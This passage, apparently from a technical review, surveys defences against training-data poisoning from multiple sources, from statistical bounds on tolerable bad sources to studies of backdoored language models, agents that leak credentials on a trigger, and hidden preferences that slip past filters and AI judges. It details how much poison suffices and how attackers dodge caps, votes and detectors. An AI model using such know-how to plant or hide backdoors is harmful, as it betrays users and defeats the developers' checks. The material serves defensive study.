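The trusted set doesn't always have to be large, though. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies problems in which untrusted data support several answers, one of them roughly right. The number of verified examples needed to choose among them grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. But the verified examples must come from the distribution the defender cares about.

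A second limit is that an attacker can imitate the trusted data. Charikar and colleagues argue that poison resembling honest data can shift the overall result only a little. The factory manager planted 40 of the 500 readings at each of three sensors. If the rest of a sensor's readings match the trusted distribution, its discrepancy can be at most 40/500, or 0.08. Under Konstantinov and Lampert's guarantee, with equal weights for all 20 sensors, the three together add at most 3 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.08, or 2.4 percentage points, to the limit on the model's error.

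This limit applies only to the average over all days. If solvent indicates bad air on 2 percent of days, the manager could make every one of those forecasts wrong and stay within the limit.

An attacker can imitate the trusted set more easily after seeing it. When sources must keep their data private, Konstantinov and Lampert suggest sending them the trusted set so that they can compute their own discrepancies. This would show a dishonest source what to copy. The source could also report a false discrepancy, unless secure hardware does the calculation.

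The third limit is that the estimated discrepancy between any two finite samples is large when the class of models is very flexible. A neural network that can memorise its training data will fit both the flipped labels and the trusted labels perfectly, so the estimate is 1 even for two honest sources.

Simple models have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a defender compares two sets of 100 reviews of the same product, with 25 features per review, as in the Amazon experiment. The true discrepancy is 0, and after flipping, the merged labels are effectively random. But a least-squares classifier would still get about 65 percent of its 200 training labels right, so the estimated discrepancy would be about 0.30.

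This error does less damage than it seems to, because adding the same amount to every discrepancy doesn't change the best weights. But it inflates the estimates for small sources more, which puts them at a disadvantage, and it favours the trusted set, whose discrepancy from itself is exactly 0. A defender can remove most of the error by training the classifier on half of each data set and measuring its error rates on the other half.

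### Weighting without a trusted set

*Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the weights during training and needs no trusted set. The method relies on neural networks usually learning consistent patterns before they memorise random errors. Early in training, the model is therefore worse at predicting the labels of a source with many wrong labels, which gives that source a higher loss.

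The method keeps a count for each source. The count rises by one whenever the source's recent loss is more than 0.8 standard deviations above the other sources' average. Otherwise it falls by one, but never below zero. At the default settings, a count of 100 reduces the source's influence on the model to 79 percent of normal, and a count of 400 reduces it to 7 percent.

In a test on film reviews where 4 of the 10 sources had random labels, accuracy was 71.95 percent with the method and 65.01 percent without it. When all sources kept their original labels, the method made almost no difference. Random labels are easy for the method to handle, however, because they contain no pattern to learn. A coordinated attacker would supply consistent false labels, which a network can learn quickly and with low loss. Capstick and colleagues warn that data about minority groups can look like noise.

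### Comparing sources of text

The discrepancy is hard to use in its original form because most text for training language models has no yes-or-no labels, and the models are flexible enough to memorise a lot of it. Researchers compare text sources in other ways, but mostly to find useful data rather than poison.

One way to measure a source's departure from trusted data is to test how well existing models predict its text. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) collected the losses of 90 public language models on 9,841 web domains. They chose training data from domains where the models with the lowest loss also did best on a benchmark. In their first experiments, this beat random selection and came close to the best hand-designed filter. In later experiments, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, it gave no benefit when the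 data had already been heavily filtered.

This method appeals to defenders because it scales. Comparing nearly 10,000 domains required no language model training, whereas a leave-one-source-out test would need a training run for each domain. But an unusual loss is weak evidence of poisoning. Text in a rare dialect can have a high loss, and fluent propaganda copied from news agencies may have an ordinary one.

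Comparing word counts takes even less computing. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely the word frequencies in a training corpus match those in a benchmark. On each of eight benchmarks, this measure correctly ranked three corpora by the accuracy of the largest models trained on them. Random subsets of the same corpus had nearly identical scores, so the differences between corpora weren't just sampling noise. A defender can make a similar check by splitting a source in half and comparing the halves.

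A third approach uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. To compare two sources, researchers often compute the maximum mean discrepancy. Despite its name, this involves no model's error rate:

MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the two sources have the same distribution, the terms cancel, apart from sampling noise. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this measure to predict how much a fine-tuning data set would help, based on its distance from a well-regarded set on the same subject. The correlation between predicted and actual results was above 0.70 in mathematics, science and medicine, but weak in finance and law. Even the strong correlations may overstate how well the method works. In medicine, for example, the candidates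 were one medical data set and seven general ones, so the difference in subject could account for much of the correlation.

A statistically significant difference in embeddings is also little reason to discard a source. *CondRelBench* (2026) applied this test to medical abstracts from PubMed, posts from Reddit and synthetic text, and every pair differed significantly, as expected of such different kinds of writing. A defender who discarded every source that differed significantly from a trusted set would keep almost no data.

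A classifier can often identify which source a text came from, even when the sources seem alike. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier to distinguish C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three corpora filtered from Common Crawl in similar ways. It identified the right corpus 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. On C4 and FineWeb alone, it reached 88 percent, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63 percent.

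Much of the difference was in formatting. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar features, accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell to 72 percent. A defender should also remove these features before comparing sources, or the test may mostly detect which software extracted the text. A source shouldn't be discarded just because it is easy to identify. Mansour and Heckel also trained models on equal total amounts of text, and the one trained on a mixture of seven corpora predicted two outside benchmarks better than any model trained on a single corpus.

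The most direct evidence about poison comes from *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026), which studies fine-tuning data written by a model with a hidden preference, such as a liking for Catholicism or the United Kingdom. Even after the attacker removes every explicit mention of the subject, a model trained on the data picks up the preference, and checks on single examples don't reliably detect the poison.

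Jürß and Liò compare each answer with the answers that clean models give to the same prompt. They subtract the clean embedding from the suspect one and average the differences over the data set. Quirks of individual answers mostly cancel out, while a small consistent shift in one direction remains. They then look for the topics closest to that direction. When they had a clean version of the model that wrote the data, a related term was among the 20 closest in 97 percent of cases, and the method wrongly matched other topics 7 percent of the time. With other clean models, the figures were 57 and 11 percent.

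Comparing answers to the same prompts avoids the main weakness of the other text comparisons, because a difference in subject matter can't be mistaken for poison. But the results are for data sets in which the biased model generated every example. If it had generated only a tenth of them, the average shift would be about a tenth as large. A defender would then do better to compute the shift separately for each vendor or annotator, so that examples from honest contributors don't dilute it.

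## How many bad sources can be tolerated

A defender without a trusted set can still compare the sources with one another. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that this defeats any attacker who controls fewer than half of the sources, provided the honest sources all supply the same kind of data, and enough of it. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A class of models is PAC-learnable if a learner with enough data will very probably get as close as desired to the best model in the class.

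### Why merging the data fails

If the examples are pooled without being grouped by source, an attacker who corrupts a share α of them can cause error that no amount of extra data removes. Konstantinov and colleagues cite two older results that show this. If the attacker chooses which examples to alter, no method has a better than even chance of an error below 2α. If the attacker can alter only a randomly chosen set, no method can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α).

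Suppose each of the city's 20 sensors now supplies 10,000 readings, and the attacker controls four sensors, so α = 0.2. Solvent appears in 12.5 percent of honest readings and always means bad air. The 16 honest sensors therefore supply 20,000 solvent readings with the label "bad". The attacker's four sensors supply 40,000 readings, and the attacker makes 20,000 of them solvent readings with the label "good".

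In the merged data, the two labels are tied at 20,000 each. The pool would look the same if solvent meant good air and the attacker were claiming the opposite, so a learner can only guess, and a wrong guess adds 12.5 percentage points to the error. Collecting a hundred times as many readings would not break the tie. But if the city groups the readings by sensor, it can see that 16 sensors link solvent with bad air and only four link it with good air.

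Konstantinov and colleagues use a construction like this to prove a lower bound on the error of any learner that merges its sources. For some distribution of data, an attacker can force an error above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20. With α = 0.2, the bound is about 0.03. The bound is conservative, since in the example the learner's error is four times as large half of the time.

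### A learner that uses the grouping

The learner that Konstantinov and colleagues propose works in three steps:

1. Measure the discrepancy between every pair of sources, meaning the largest gap between any model's average errors on the two.
2. Keep a source if its discrepancy is below a threshold for at least half of the other sources.
3. Merge the sources that remain, and choose the model with the lowest error on them.

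The threshold is just high enough that honest sources, which differ only by chance, will almost certainly all fall within it of one another.

In the city, a sensor passes the test if it is close to at least 10 of the other 19. Each honest sensor is close to the 15 other honest ones, so it passes. A bad sensor has only three other bad sensors to be close to, so to pass it must also be close to at least seven honest ones. If it is, every model makes roughly the same error on its data as on honest data, and keeping it does little harm. The argument works for up to nine bad sensors. With ten, an honest sensor has only nine other honest sensors to be close to and may fail the test.

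If k sources are honest and each source supplies m examples, the resulting model's error exceeds that of the best model by at most about

1/√(km) + α/√m

leaving out constants and logarithms. The 1/√(km) part is the usual error from learning from all the honest data, and the α/√m part is the harm that undetected bad sources can still do. The learner doesn't need to know α, and when nobody is cheating it does about as well as simple merging.

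For the city, 1/√(km) is 1/√160,000, or 0.0025, and α/√m is 0.2/√10,000, or 0.002. Their sum, 0.0045, is far below the 0.03 that an attacker can force on a learner that merges, and also below the 1/√10,000, or 0.01, for one honest sensor learning alone. The owners of honest sensors therefore gain by sharing data, even when some of their partners are malicious.

The missing constants matter, however. With the constants in the paper and 95 percent confidence, the guarantee for the city is about 0.09, plus an allowance for the flexibility of the model class, which is worse than the floor of 0.03 for merging. With a million readings per sensor, the 0.09 would fall to 0.009 and the floor would not change, so guaranteeing the advantage takes a lot of data.

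The same constants make the threshold very lenient on small data sets. For 20 sensors with 500 readings each, the threshold is at least 0.52. The factory manager's planted readings change a sensor's discrepancy by only about 0.08, so all three poisoned sensors would pass. For a neural network that can memorise its training data, the threshold must be so high that every source passes, and the learner ends up merging all the sources as it would without the filter.

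The guarantee covers only average error, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor. It also assumes the attacker picks the sources before seeing the data. If the attacker sees all the data first, Konstantinov and colleagues can prove only a weaker rate, with the fourth root of α in place of α. In the city example, this raises the 0.002 to 0.0067. They suspect the difference comes from their method of proof.

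### More data from each source

A defender can collect more data by adding sources or by getting more from each one. The table compares the two for α = 0.2, again omitting constants.

| Sources | Examples per source | 1/√(km) | α/√m | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 0.0045 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.00025 | 0.002 | 0.00225 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0002 | 0.00045 |

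The last two rows contain the same total amount of data. Adding sources reduces only the ordinary learning error, because the attacker's share stays the same.

Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, for any learner and any number of sources, an attacker can force an error above α/(8m) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, where α is the fraction of bad sources and m is the number of examples from each source. The attacker can do this by mislabeling rare events. Suppose a chemical appears in one reading in 100,000, so that only about one honest sensor in ten ever records it. Among 20,000 sensors, about 1,600 of the 16,000 honest ones report it with the right label. The attacker controls the other 4,000 and can have 1,600 of them report it once each with the wrong label. The two groups look the same, so grouping the readings by sensor doesn't help. If every sensor supplied a hundred times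 as many readings, each honest one would record the chemical about ten times, and sensors reporting the right label would outnumber the attacker's four to one.

This is a problem for a defender who groups web pages by site, since many sites are tiny. With 20 pages per site and α = 0.2, α/√m is 0.045, however many sites there are. Pooling small sites at random increases the harm. If 1 percent of sites are bad, nearly 10 percent of random groups of ten will contain a bad site. Each group has ten times as much data, which would by itself divide the harm by about 3, but the fraction of groups that are corrupted is almost ten times as high.

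Konstantinov and colleagues show that harm falling as α/m is unavoidable, but the harm their learner allows falls much more slowly, as α/√m. Work on a related problem suggests that α/√m is usually the right figure.

### Learning from untrusted batches

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) considers a phone company that wants to know which words people mean when they make a certain typing error. Each user supplies a small batch of examples, too few to answer the question alone, and some users are malicious.

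Suppose 60 percent of people who make the error mean a particular word, and 10 percent of users are bad. If the bad users all deny ever meaning that word, they lower the average from 60 to 54 percent. But with 100 examples per user, the figure for an honest user has a standard deviation of only about 5 percentage points, so a user who reports zero is easy to spot. Bad users who want to blend in might report 45 percent, which is three standard deviations below 60, and this moves the average by only 1.5 points. The same strategy has less effect when each user supplies more examples, and with 10,000 it moves the average by only 0.15 points.

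Qiao and Valiant proved that this is close to the best any defender can do. They measure the total error, which is the sum of the errors in the estimated probabilities of all the words. Even with infinitely many users, no method has a better than even chance of getting it below

2η + α/√(2m)

where η is the furthest that any honest user's habits may be from the general pattern. If all honest users are alike and α = 0.1, the limit is 0.071 with one example per user, 0.0071 with 100, and 0.0007 with 10,000. But more data does nothing to reduce the 2η.

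Their own method reaches this limit, up to a constant factor, but they proved this only for cases where fewer than 1 in 900 users are bad. The method also has to estimate the probability of every possible set of words, and 30 words can form more than a billion sets.

*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) removed both restrictions. Its method looks for a set of words on which many users are far from the median user. It then deletes some of those users at random, with a higher probability for the more extreme ones, until chance could explain the remaining differences. Under the conditions of the proof, each deletion removes a bad user with a probability of at least 95 percent.

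The proof covers corrupted fractions up to 0.4. Its constant is so large that, with α = 0.1, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires more than about 23,000 examples from each user. The method did much better in simulations, where up to 49 percent of the batches were bad. It ran in a fraction of a second and was nearly as accurate as an estimator that used only the good batches.

In *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, Jain and Orlitsky (2020) extended the approach to classification, which is closer to the city's problem. Given enough batches, the extra error is on the order of α√(log(1/α)/m). They describe this as optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so α/√m looks like the right figure when labels are noisy. The learner also keeps all but a share α/6 of the honest batches, so with α = 0.2 it discards at most one honest batch in 30.

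For most classes of models, however, Jain and Orlitsky prove only that such a learner exists, but don't give a practical way to run it. They do give a fast algorithm for one simple class of models, whose output depends on whether a single number falls within certain ranges.

### When half or more of the sources are bad

If ten of the city's sensors link solvent with bad air and ten link it with good air, the data gives no way to tell which ten to believe. For this reason, Qiao and Valiant point out, a useful estimate is impossible once half of the sources are bad. An attacker who can create many false identities may reach that share easily.

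There are two ways around the limit on bad sources. One is to let the learner return several answers, at least one of which should be roughly right. If 80 percent of the sources are bad, a fifth are honest, so the learner may need to return about five answers. The other is to use a small amount of verified data, which can also pick the right answer from such a list.

Suppose the city has five candidate models. The right one is wrong on 5 percent of days and the others on 15 percent. On the inspector's 300 trusted readings, the right model would make about 15 errors and each of the others about 45, a gap of roughly four standard deviations. So 300 readings are enough to choose among the five models, even though they might be too few to train a good one.

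This fits the earlier experiments in which a trusted set helped even when most sources were corrupted. A representative trusted set therefore removes the one-half limit.

### When honest sources differ

The guarantee for fewer than half bad sources assumes that the honest sources all have the same distribution. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) relaxes this assumption by allowing honest sources to see different inputs, as long as they would all give the same input the same label. The aim is low error for every honest source, not just on average.

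Qiao proved that no single model can guarantee this, even with unlimited data and only one bad source. Suppose only two of the city's 20 sensors ever record solvent, and one labels every solvent reading "bad" while the other labels every one "good". One of them must be giving false labels, but the other 18 have no solvent readings that could show which. Whichever label the model learns, it may be wrong on every solvent reading from the honest sensor. A majority of honest sources helps only on inputs that appear in most sources' data.

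The problem becomes solvable if each source can have its own model. With n sources, a fraction α of them corrupted, the total data needed is on the order of αn + ln n times the amount needed for one source alone. If ten of 1,000 sources are bad, that is about 17 times as much, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 times if each model were trained separately. But the learner has to search through subsets of sources, which takes exponential time, and Qiao conjectures that no fast method can save much data. Separate models are also of little use to a developer who wants to train one language model for everybody.

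A result from July 2026 puts a figure on the cost of differences. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, study a defender who wants the model that is best on average across all sources. If h is the typical distance between one source's ideal model and that average, the error can't be guaranteed below a constant times

√(d/(mN)) + √α·h + α/√m

where N is the number of sources and d is the number of parameters in the model. More data per source shrinks every part except √α·h.

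To see where √α·h comes from, suppose the city wants the average level of some chemical across 100 sites. Ninety-six sensors agree, and four report levels 50 units higher. If all 100 are honest, the typical distance from the average is about 10 units, and the four high readings rightly raise the average by 2. If the four readings are false and the true levels there match those at the other 96 sites, the correct average is 2 units lower. The formula gives the same difference, since √0.04 × 10 = 2. More readings from those four sensors would measure the 50-unit difference more precisely but wouldn't show whether it was real, as it could be for an honest sensor beside a paint shop.

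Tian and colleagues also found a weakness in methods that score each source and discard the worst, including Konstantinov and colleagues' learner. If the goal is to estimate an average with d components, chance moves each honest source's estimate by about √(d/m), but in different directions, so most of these errors cancel. Bad sources can all be off by that same distance in one direction. Each then scores as well as an honest source, but together they move the result by about α√(d/m). This is √d times the α/√m in the lower bound, or 100 times for 10,000 components.

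Tian and colleagues address this by examining the sources together. They look for a direction in which the sources vary more than they should, and remove sources that lie far out along it until the excess variation disappears. This reduces the harm to about α/√m, plus any harm caused by differences among honest sources. However, their proof requires the error to curve upwards in every direction around the best model, which is generally not true of large neural networks.

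*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) shows another limit on every defence, whether or not the honest sources differ. If any bad outcome, such as a wrong forecast for one particular day, has probability μ without an attack, an attacker who controls a share α of the sources can raise that probability to at least about μ^(1−α). With α = 0.2, a 5 percent chance becomes 9.1 percent.

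To choose each example, the attacker draws a candidate that an honest source might have sent, then simulates the rest of the data collection and training. If the simulated model makes the mistake the attacker wants, the attacker sends the candidate. Otherwise, the attacker draws another. Every example sent is plausible, and none needs a false label. For a large model, however, simulating so many training runs would take a great deal of computation.

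The positive result of Konstantinov and colleagues is compatible with the attack of Mahloujifar and colleagues because a defender with enough data can make μ, the chance of a bad outcome without an attack, tiny. When α = 0.2, the attack raises a one-in-a-million chance to only about 16 in a million, and an outcome that could never happen without an attack stays impossible. Konstantinov and colleagues instead attribute the contrast to Mahloujifar and colleagues' assumption that sources have different distributions, but the attack also works when the distributions are identical.

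Sources may also differ in size or trustworthiness, and using all of them may then bring little benefit. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) examines samples with different chances of corruption. For estimating the average of bounded data, the best method ignores all samples whose chance of corruption is above a cut-off. Using those samples would improve the result by at most a constant factor. *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026) reports that when batch sizes and privacy limits vary, a very small part of the data is sometimes enough for a nearly optimal estimate. However, a defender who relies on a few large sources has to be sure that the attacker doesn't control most of them.

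### Model updates instead of data

In federated learning, participants keep their data and send a central server only updates to a shared model, such as the direction in which each parameter should change. The server can resist bad participants through robust aggregation, for example by taking the median of the updates instead of the mean. The best guarantees that Konstantinov and colleagues cite for such methods are of the order 1/√(km) + α/√m + 1/m, which is almost the same as for their own learner, since the extra 1/m is only 0.0001 in the city's case. These methods have practical algorithms, but their guarantees assume well-behaved error functions, and Tian and colleagues' results suggest that using medians also worsens the guarantee by a factor of √d. The attacker has more freedom too, because a bad participant can send a different false update in every round, including updates that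 no data set could produce. The server also has only these updates by which to judge each participant, whereas a defender who holds the data can regroup it by another provenance feature, inspect a suspicious source or retrain without it.

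## Poison that a comparison of sources misses

Comparing sources exposes poison only if the poison is concentrated in a few of them and changes something the defender measures. An attacker can spread the poison across many sources or choose poison that doesn't affect those measurements. The attacker can also pretend to be many sources, or work through a supplier the defender trusts. Measuring something else or grouping the data differently often restores some protection, but rarely all of it.

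### Backdoors that leave accuracy intact

Backdoors break the assumption that removing poison makes a model more accurate. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in simple image classifiers worked 97 to 100 percent of the time, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

A few hundred documents can be enough to poison a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. They counted the attack as successful if the phrase raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size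 and raised perplexity by more than 200.

The amount of clean text made almost no difference. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest ones, so the same 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training tokens, compared with 0.0035 percent for the smallest models. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a given number of poisoned examples worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The fine-tuned models also kept their benchmark scores.

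In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a product. Souly and colleagues didn't test this. Hu, Hu and colleagues used agents, which are models that run commands on a user's computer. Poison made up 0.1 percent of their 100-billion-token corpus, and the three later stages of training were clean. They then ran each agent 32 times on each of a set of prompts containing the trigger. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7 percent of the prompts. The rate was 51.9 percent with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 percent with 0.6 billion.

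This result is more worrying than that of the endorsement experiment by Graf and colleagues, in which clean fine-tuning removed most of a planted brand preference, especially from larger models. In the agents, the backdoor worked on 92.0 percent of prompts after the first clean stage, so the other two stages did not weaken it, and the larger models were more vulnerable. Benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent.

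The defender can regain some protection by testing for the specific behaviour an attacker might want. For an agent, obvious candidates include sending passwords to an unknown address and running a script from an unknown site. The defender then runs the leave-one-source-out test as before, but counts these actions instead of wrong answers. However, the model may misbehave only when the trigger is present, and the defender doesn't know the trigger.

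Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found some ways around this. They studied fine-tuned agents that passed 18 benchmarks but secretly sent out the user's credentials when the trigger appeared. One way was to sample the model's output at a high temperature, which makes it more random. The backdoor then sometimes fired without its trigger. Another was to have a second program inspect each action before the agent carried it out, which caught every malicious action and wrongly blocked 1.73 percent of legitimate ones. However, the malicious action was the same command every time, so the test doesn't show how well the program would catch others.

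In a third result, the backdoor usually stayed hidden only when clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones. Among models that had learned the backdoor, 31 of 36 showed it on at most 2 percent of ordinary prompts in that case, compared with 7 of 27 when clean examples were fewer. A defender who knows where each example came from could therefore train a model on one suspect source alone. If most of that source's examples are poisoned, the model may misbehave even on ordinary prompts. An attacker can prevent this by supplying enough clean examples too.

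A defender who retrains only once could easily judge a dangerous source safe. Pallakonda and colleagues used different random seeds to train four models on the same mixture, which contained close to the minimum amount of poison. The models had nearly identical training losses, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent.

### Text that looks clean

Some poison is not visible in any single example. *Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov, Dur and colleagues, studies data written by a model with a hidden preference, the kind of data that Jürß and Liò later tried to detect. The main data sets were based on 52,000 instruction examples, and their answers look short and ordinary. For example, the answer to a request for a temperature in Fahrenheit is "59°".

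Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned four main student models, including GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3, and most of them picked up the preference. They then tested eleven defences that are applied to the data before training. One of these seems to be a control that deleted a random tenth of the examples, so ten were serious attempts. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named Catholicism when asked for its favourite things, after training on data containing a hidden preference for it. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

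| What the defender did to the data | Answers naming Catholicism |
|---|---|
| Deleted a random tenth | 64% |
| Removed examples with unusual word frequencies | 74% |
| Used an AI judge that knew the attack and its target | 66% |
| Had another model paraphrase every answer | 44% |

The filters based on word frequency and AI judges flagged fewer than 6 percent of the poisoned examples, about as many as in clean data. The most successful defence was a classifier trained on real examples of the poison, which a defender wouldn't normally have. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it removed a preference for Stalin but left three other preferences in place.

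More ordinary poison can also look like honest data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 5,040 honest examples with 100 poisoned ones, which made the trained model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. They ran three anomaly detectors on the questions, the answers and the two together. Five of these nine combinations found none of the poison. The best overall caught 39 percent of it, but 63 percent of the examples it flagged were honest. An AI judge caught only 4 percent of the poison.

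These attacks violate the assumption that poison is visible in the text. A leave-one-source-out test may still catch them, because their effect on the model can be large. In one of Furukawa and Oprea's models, the share of training questions that an outsider could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38 to 8.44 percent. If one account had submitted all the poison, training with and without that account would reveal the rise, but the defender would have to measure leakage, because accuracy on the task hardly changed.

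Similarly, a defender could ask models trained with and without a vendor's data about their favourite countries, religions and politicians. Draganov and colleagues tried such direct questions on finished models. An AI judge found something wrong in every evaluation of a model whose hidden preference needed no trigger, but also in 30 percent of evaluations of a clean model, so the method needs a clean model for comparison. The method did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case.

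For these reasons, Draganov and colleagues call for combining provenance records with audits of the data as a whole and of the trained model. Jürß and Liò's method is one way to do the data audit. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists other recent work of this type, including a method for finding the affected part of an otherwise harmless data set.

A defender who can inspect the trained model can also look for a planted preference without guessing which question would expose it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that comparing a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) before and after training can reveal such a preference. A developer could train a copy of the model on each vendor's data and compare the copies' activations.

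### What a cap on each source can stop

A developer can also limit how much data any one source supplies. Whether this helps depends on whether the attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the training data.

The backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied depend on the number. Phantom Transfer depends on the share. In tests on Gemma 3, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Both are 40 percent, so adding clean data weakens this attack. Attacks meant to lower a model's general quality behave in a similar way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text is roughly

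C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1.5, for example, cutting the poisoned share to a quarter would cut the damage to an eighth.

If no source may supply more than 1 percent of the training data, a single source can still supply a million documents to a pretraining corpus of 100 million, which is 4,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. A cap of 100 documents per source might stop a lone attacker, but the developer would then need at least a million sources to fill the corpus and could use only 100 Wikipedia articles.

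Caps are more useful in fine-tuning, where the data sets are smaller. A 1 percent cap on a data set of 52,000 examples allows 520. Pallakonda and colleagues never managed to install their backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. But in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), about 23 made a different backdoor work more than 90 percent of the time. The table applies the 1 percent cap to each attack, assuming that the number of poisoned examples needed stays the same in a larger data set.

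| Attack | Training set | Limit for one source | Poison needed | Would the cap stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger phrase | 100 million documents | 1,000,000 | 250 documents | No |
| Backdoor needing few examples | 52,000 examples | 520 | About 23 examples | No |
| Agent that sends out credentials | 52,000 examples | 520 | At least 750 examples | Yes |
| Hidden preference | 52,000 examples | 520 | A large share of the data | Probably |

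These are calculations, since none of these teams tested a cap. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained are harder to place in the table. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents. With a less effective trigger, the agent issued the attacker's command on 20 percent of prompts at that amount and on 1.4 percent with 2,500 poisoned documents. They trained only one model at the lower amount. The corpus was always the same size, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

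A cap on each source also doesn't help if many honest sources carry the poison, or if one attacker controls several sources. With a limit of 520 examples per source, two accounts could supply 1,040, more than enough for the credential attack.

### Poison spread over honest sources

Honest contributors can pass on poison without knowing it. On the web, this would happen through the reader comments that Graf and colleagues followed with their HALFLIFE analysis. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) simulated the same problem in federated learning in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. In their simulation, ten honest organisations fine-tuned a shared language model, each on its own data. When 2 percent of every organisation's data was poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 70 percent of the time. At 6 percent, it worked about 95 percent of the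 time. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly in both cases.

If all ten organisations hold the same poison in the same proportion, the assumption that most sources are clean is false, and comparing them cannot reveal the poison, even with unlimited data.

Zhao and colleagues tested three defences while varying how many of ten organisations had any poison. Two of the defences, Krum and FreqFed, kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the organisations were affected. Without a defence, the rate exceeded 60 percent when four were affected. All three defences failed once most of the organisations were affected. Zhao and colleagues conclude that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, but their results show that thin poison can be detectable if enough sources have none.

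When most sources contain poison, the defender needs to group the data differently. Zhao and colleagues suppose the organisations collected the poison from public data or crowdsourcing. If all ten had downloaded the same public collection of chats, they could group their examples by original collection, provided each had recorded where its examples came from.

*ProtegoFed* (2026) groups individual examples instead of comparing sources. It looks for suspicious clusters within each organisation's data, then clusters again across organisations. The second step is meant to correct for organisations whose data is mostly poisoned, where the poison can look normal. The method relies on poisoned examples sharing some trait that clean ones lack, so it may do less well against a hidden preference, which is spread faintly over ordinary answers.

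### One party behind many sources

A vote among sources is reliable only if the sources are independent. An attacker who opens enough fake accounts can outvote the honest contributors.

Fake identities also weaken one of the better defences against clean-looking poison. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, start from the idea that vendors hired for the same task will all teach the intended skill, but will usually differ in any unwanted behaviour they teach. The method has three steps:

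1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each vendor's data.
2. Use the copies together to write a new answer to every prompt in the data, choosing each word according to what the copies agree on.
3. Train a fresh model on the new answers.

Suppose the original model has a 5 percent chance of naming the panda as its favourite animal. A copy trained on vendor A's data has a 60 percent chance, while copies trained on data from vendors B and C stay at 5 percent. Averaging the three copies would give 23 percent, so much of A's influence would remain. Narang and colleagues instead take the lowest of the three probabilities for each possible word, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent. The panda's probability is back to 5 percent before rescaling.

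The defender doesn't need to know which vendor is bad or what it planted. In tests, the method suppressed hidden animal preferences and kept the skill that all the vendors were supposed to teach. In another test, it reduced unsafe medical advice and kept the model's ability to recognise what users were asking for. The method takes one training run per vendor plus a final one, which is feasible for ten vendors but not for a million websites.

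Narang and colleagues assume that the developer knows which vendor supplied each example, and that more vendors teach the intended skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour. An attacker posing as several vendors could break the second assumption. The number of identities the attacker needs depends on the rule. If every copy must agree, one honest vendor can block the panda, but one bad vendor can also block a useful skill by leaving it out. For skills that only some vendors teach, Narang and colleagues offer a looser rule that requires only a quorum. With a quorum of three out of five, an attacker posing as three vendors could get the panda through.

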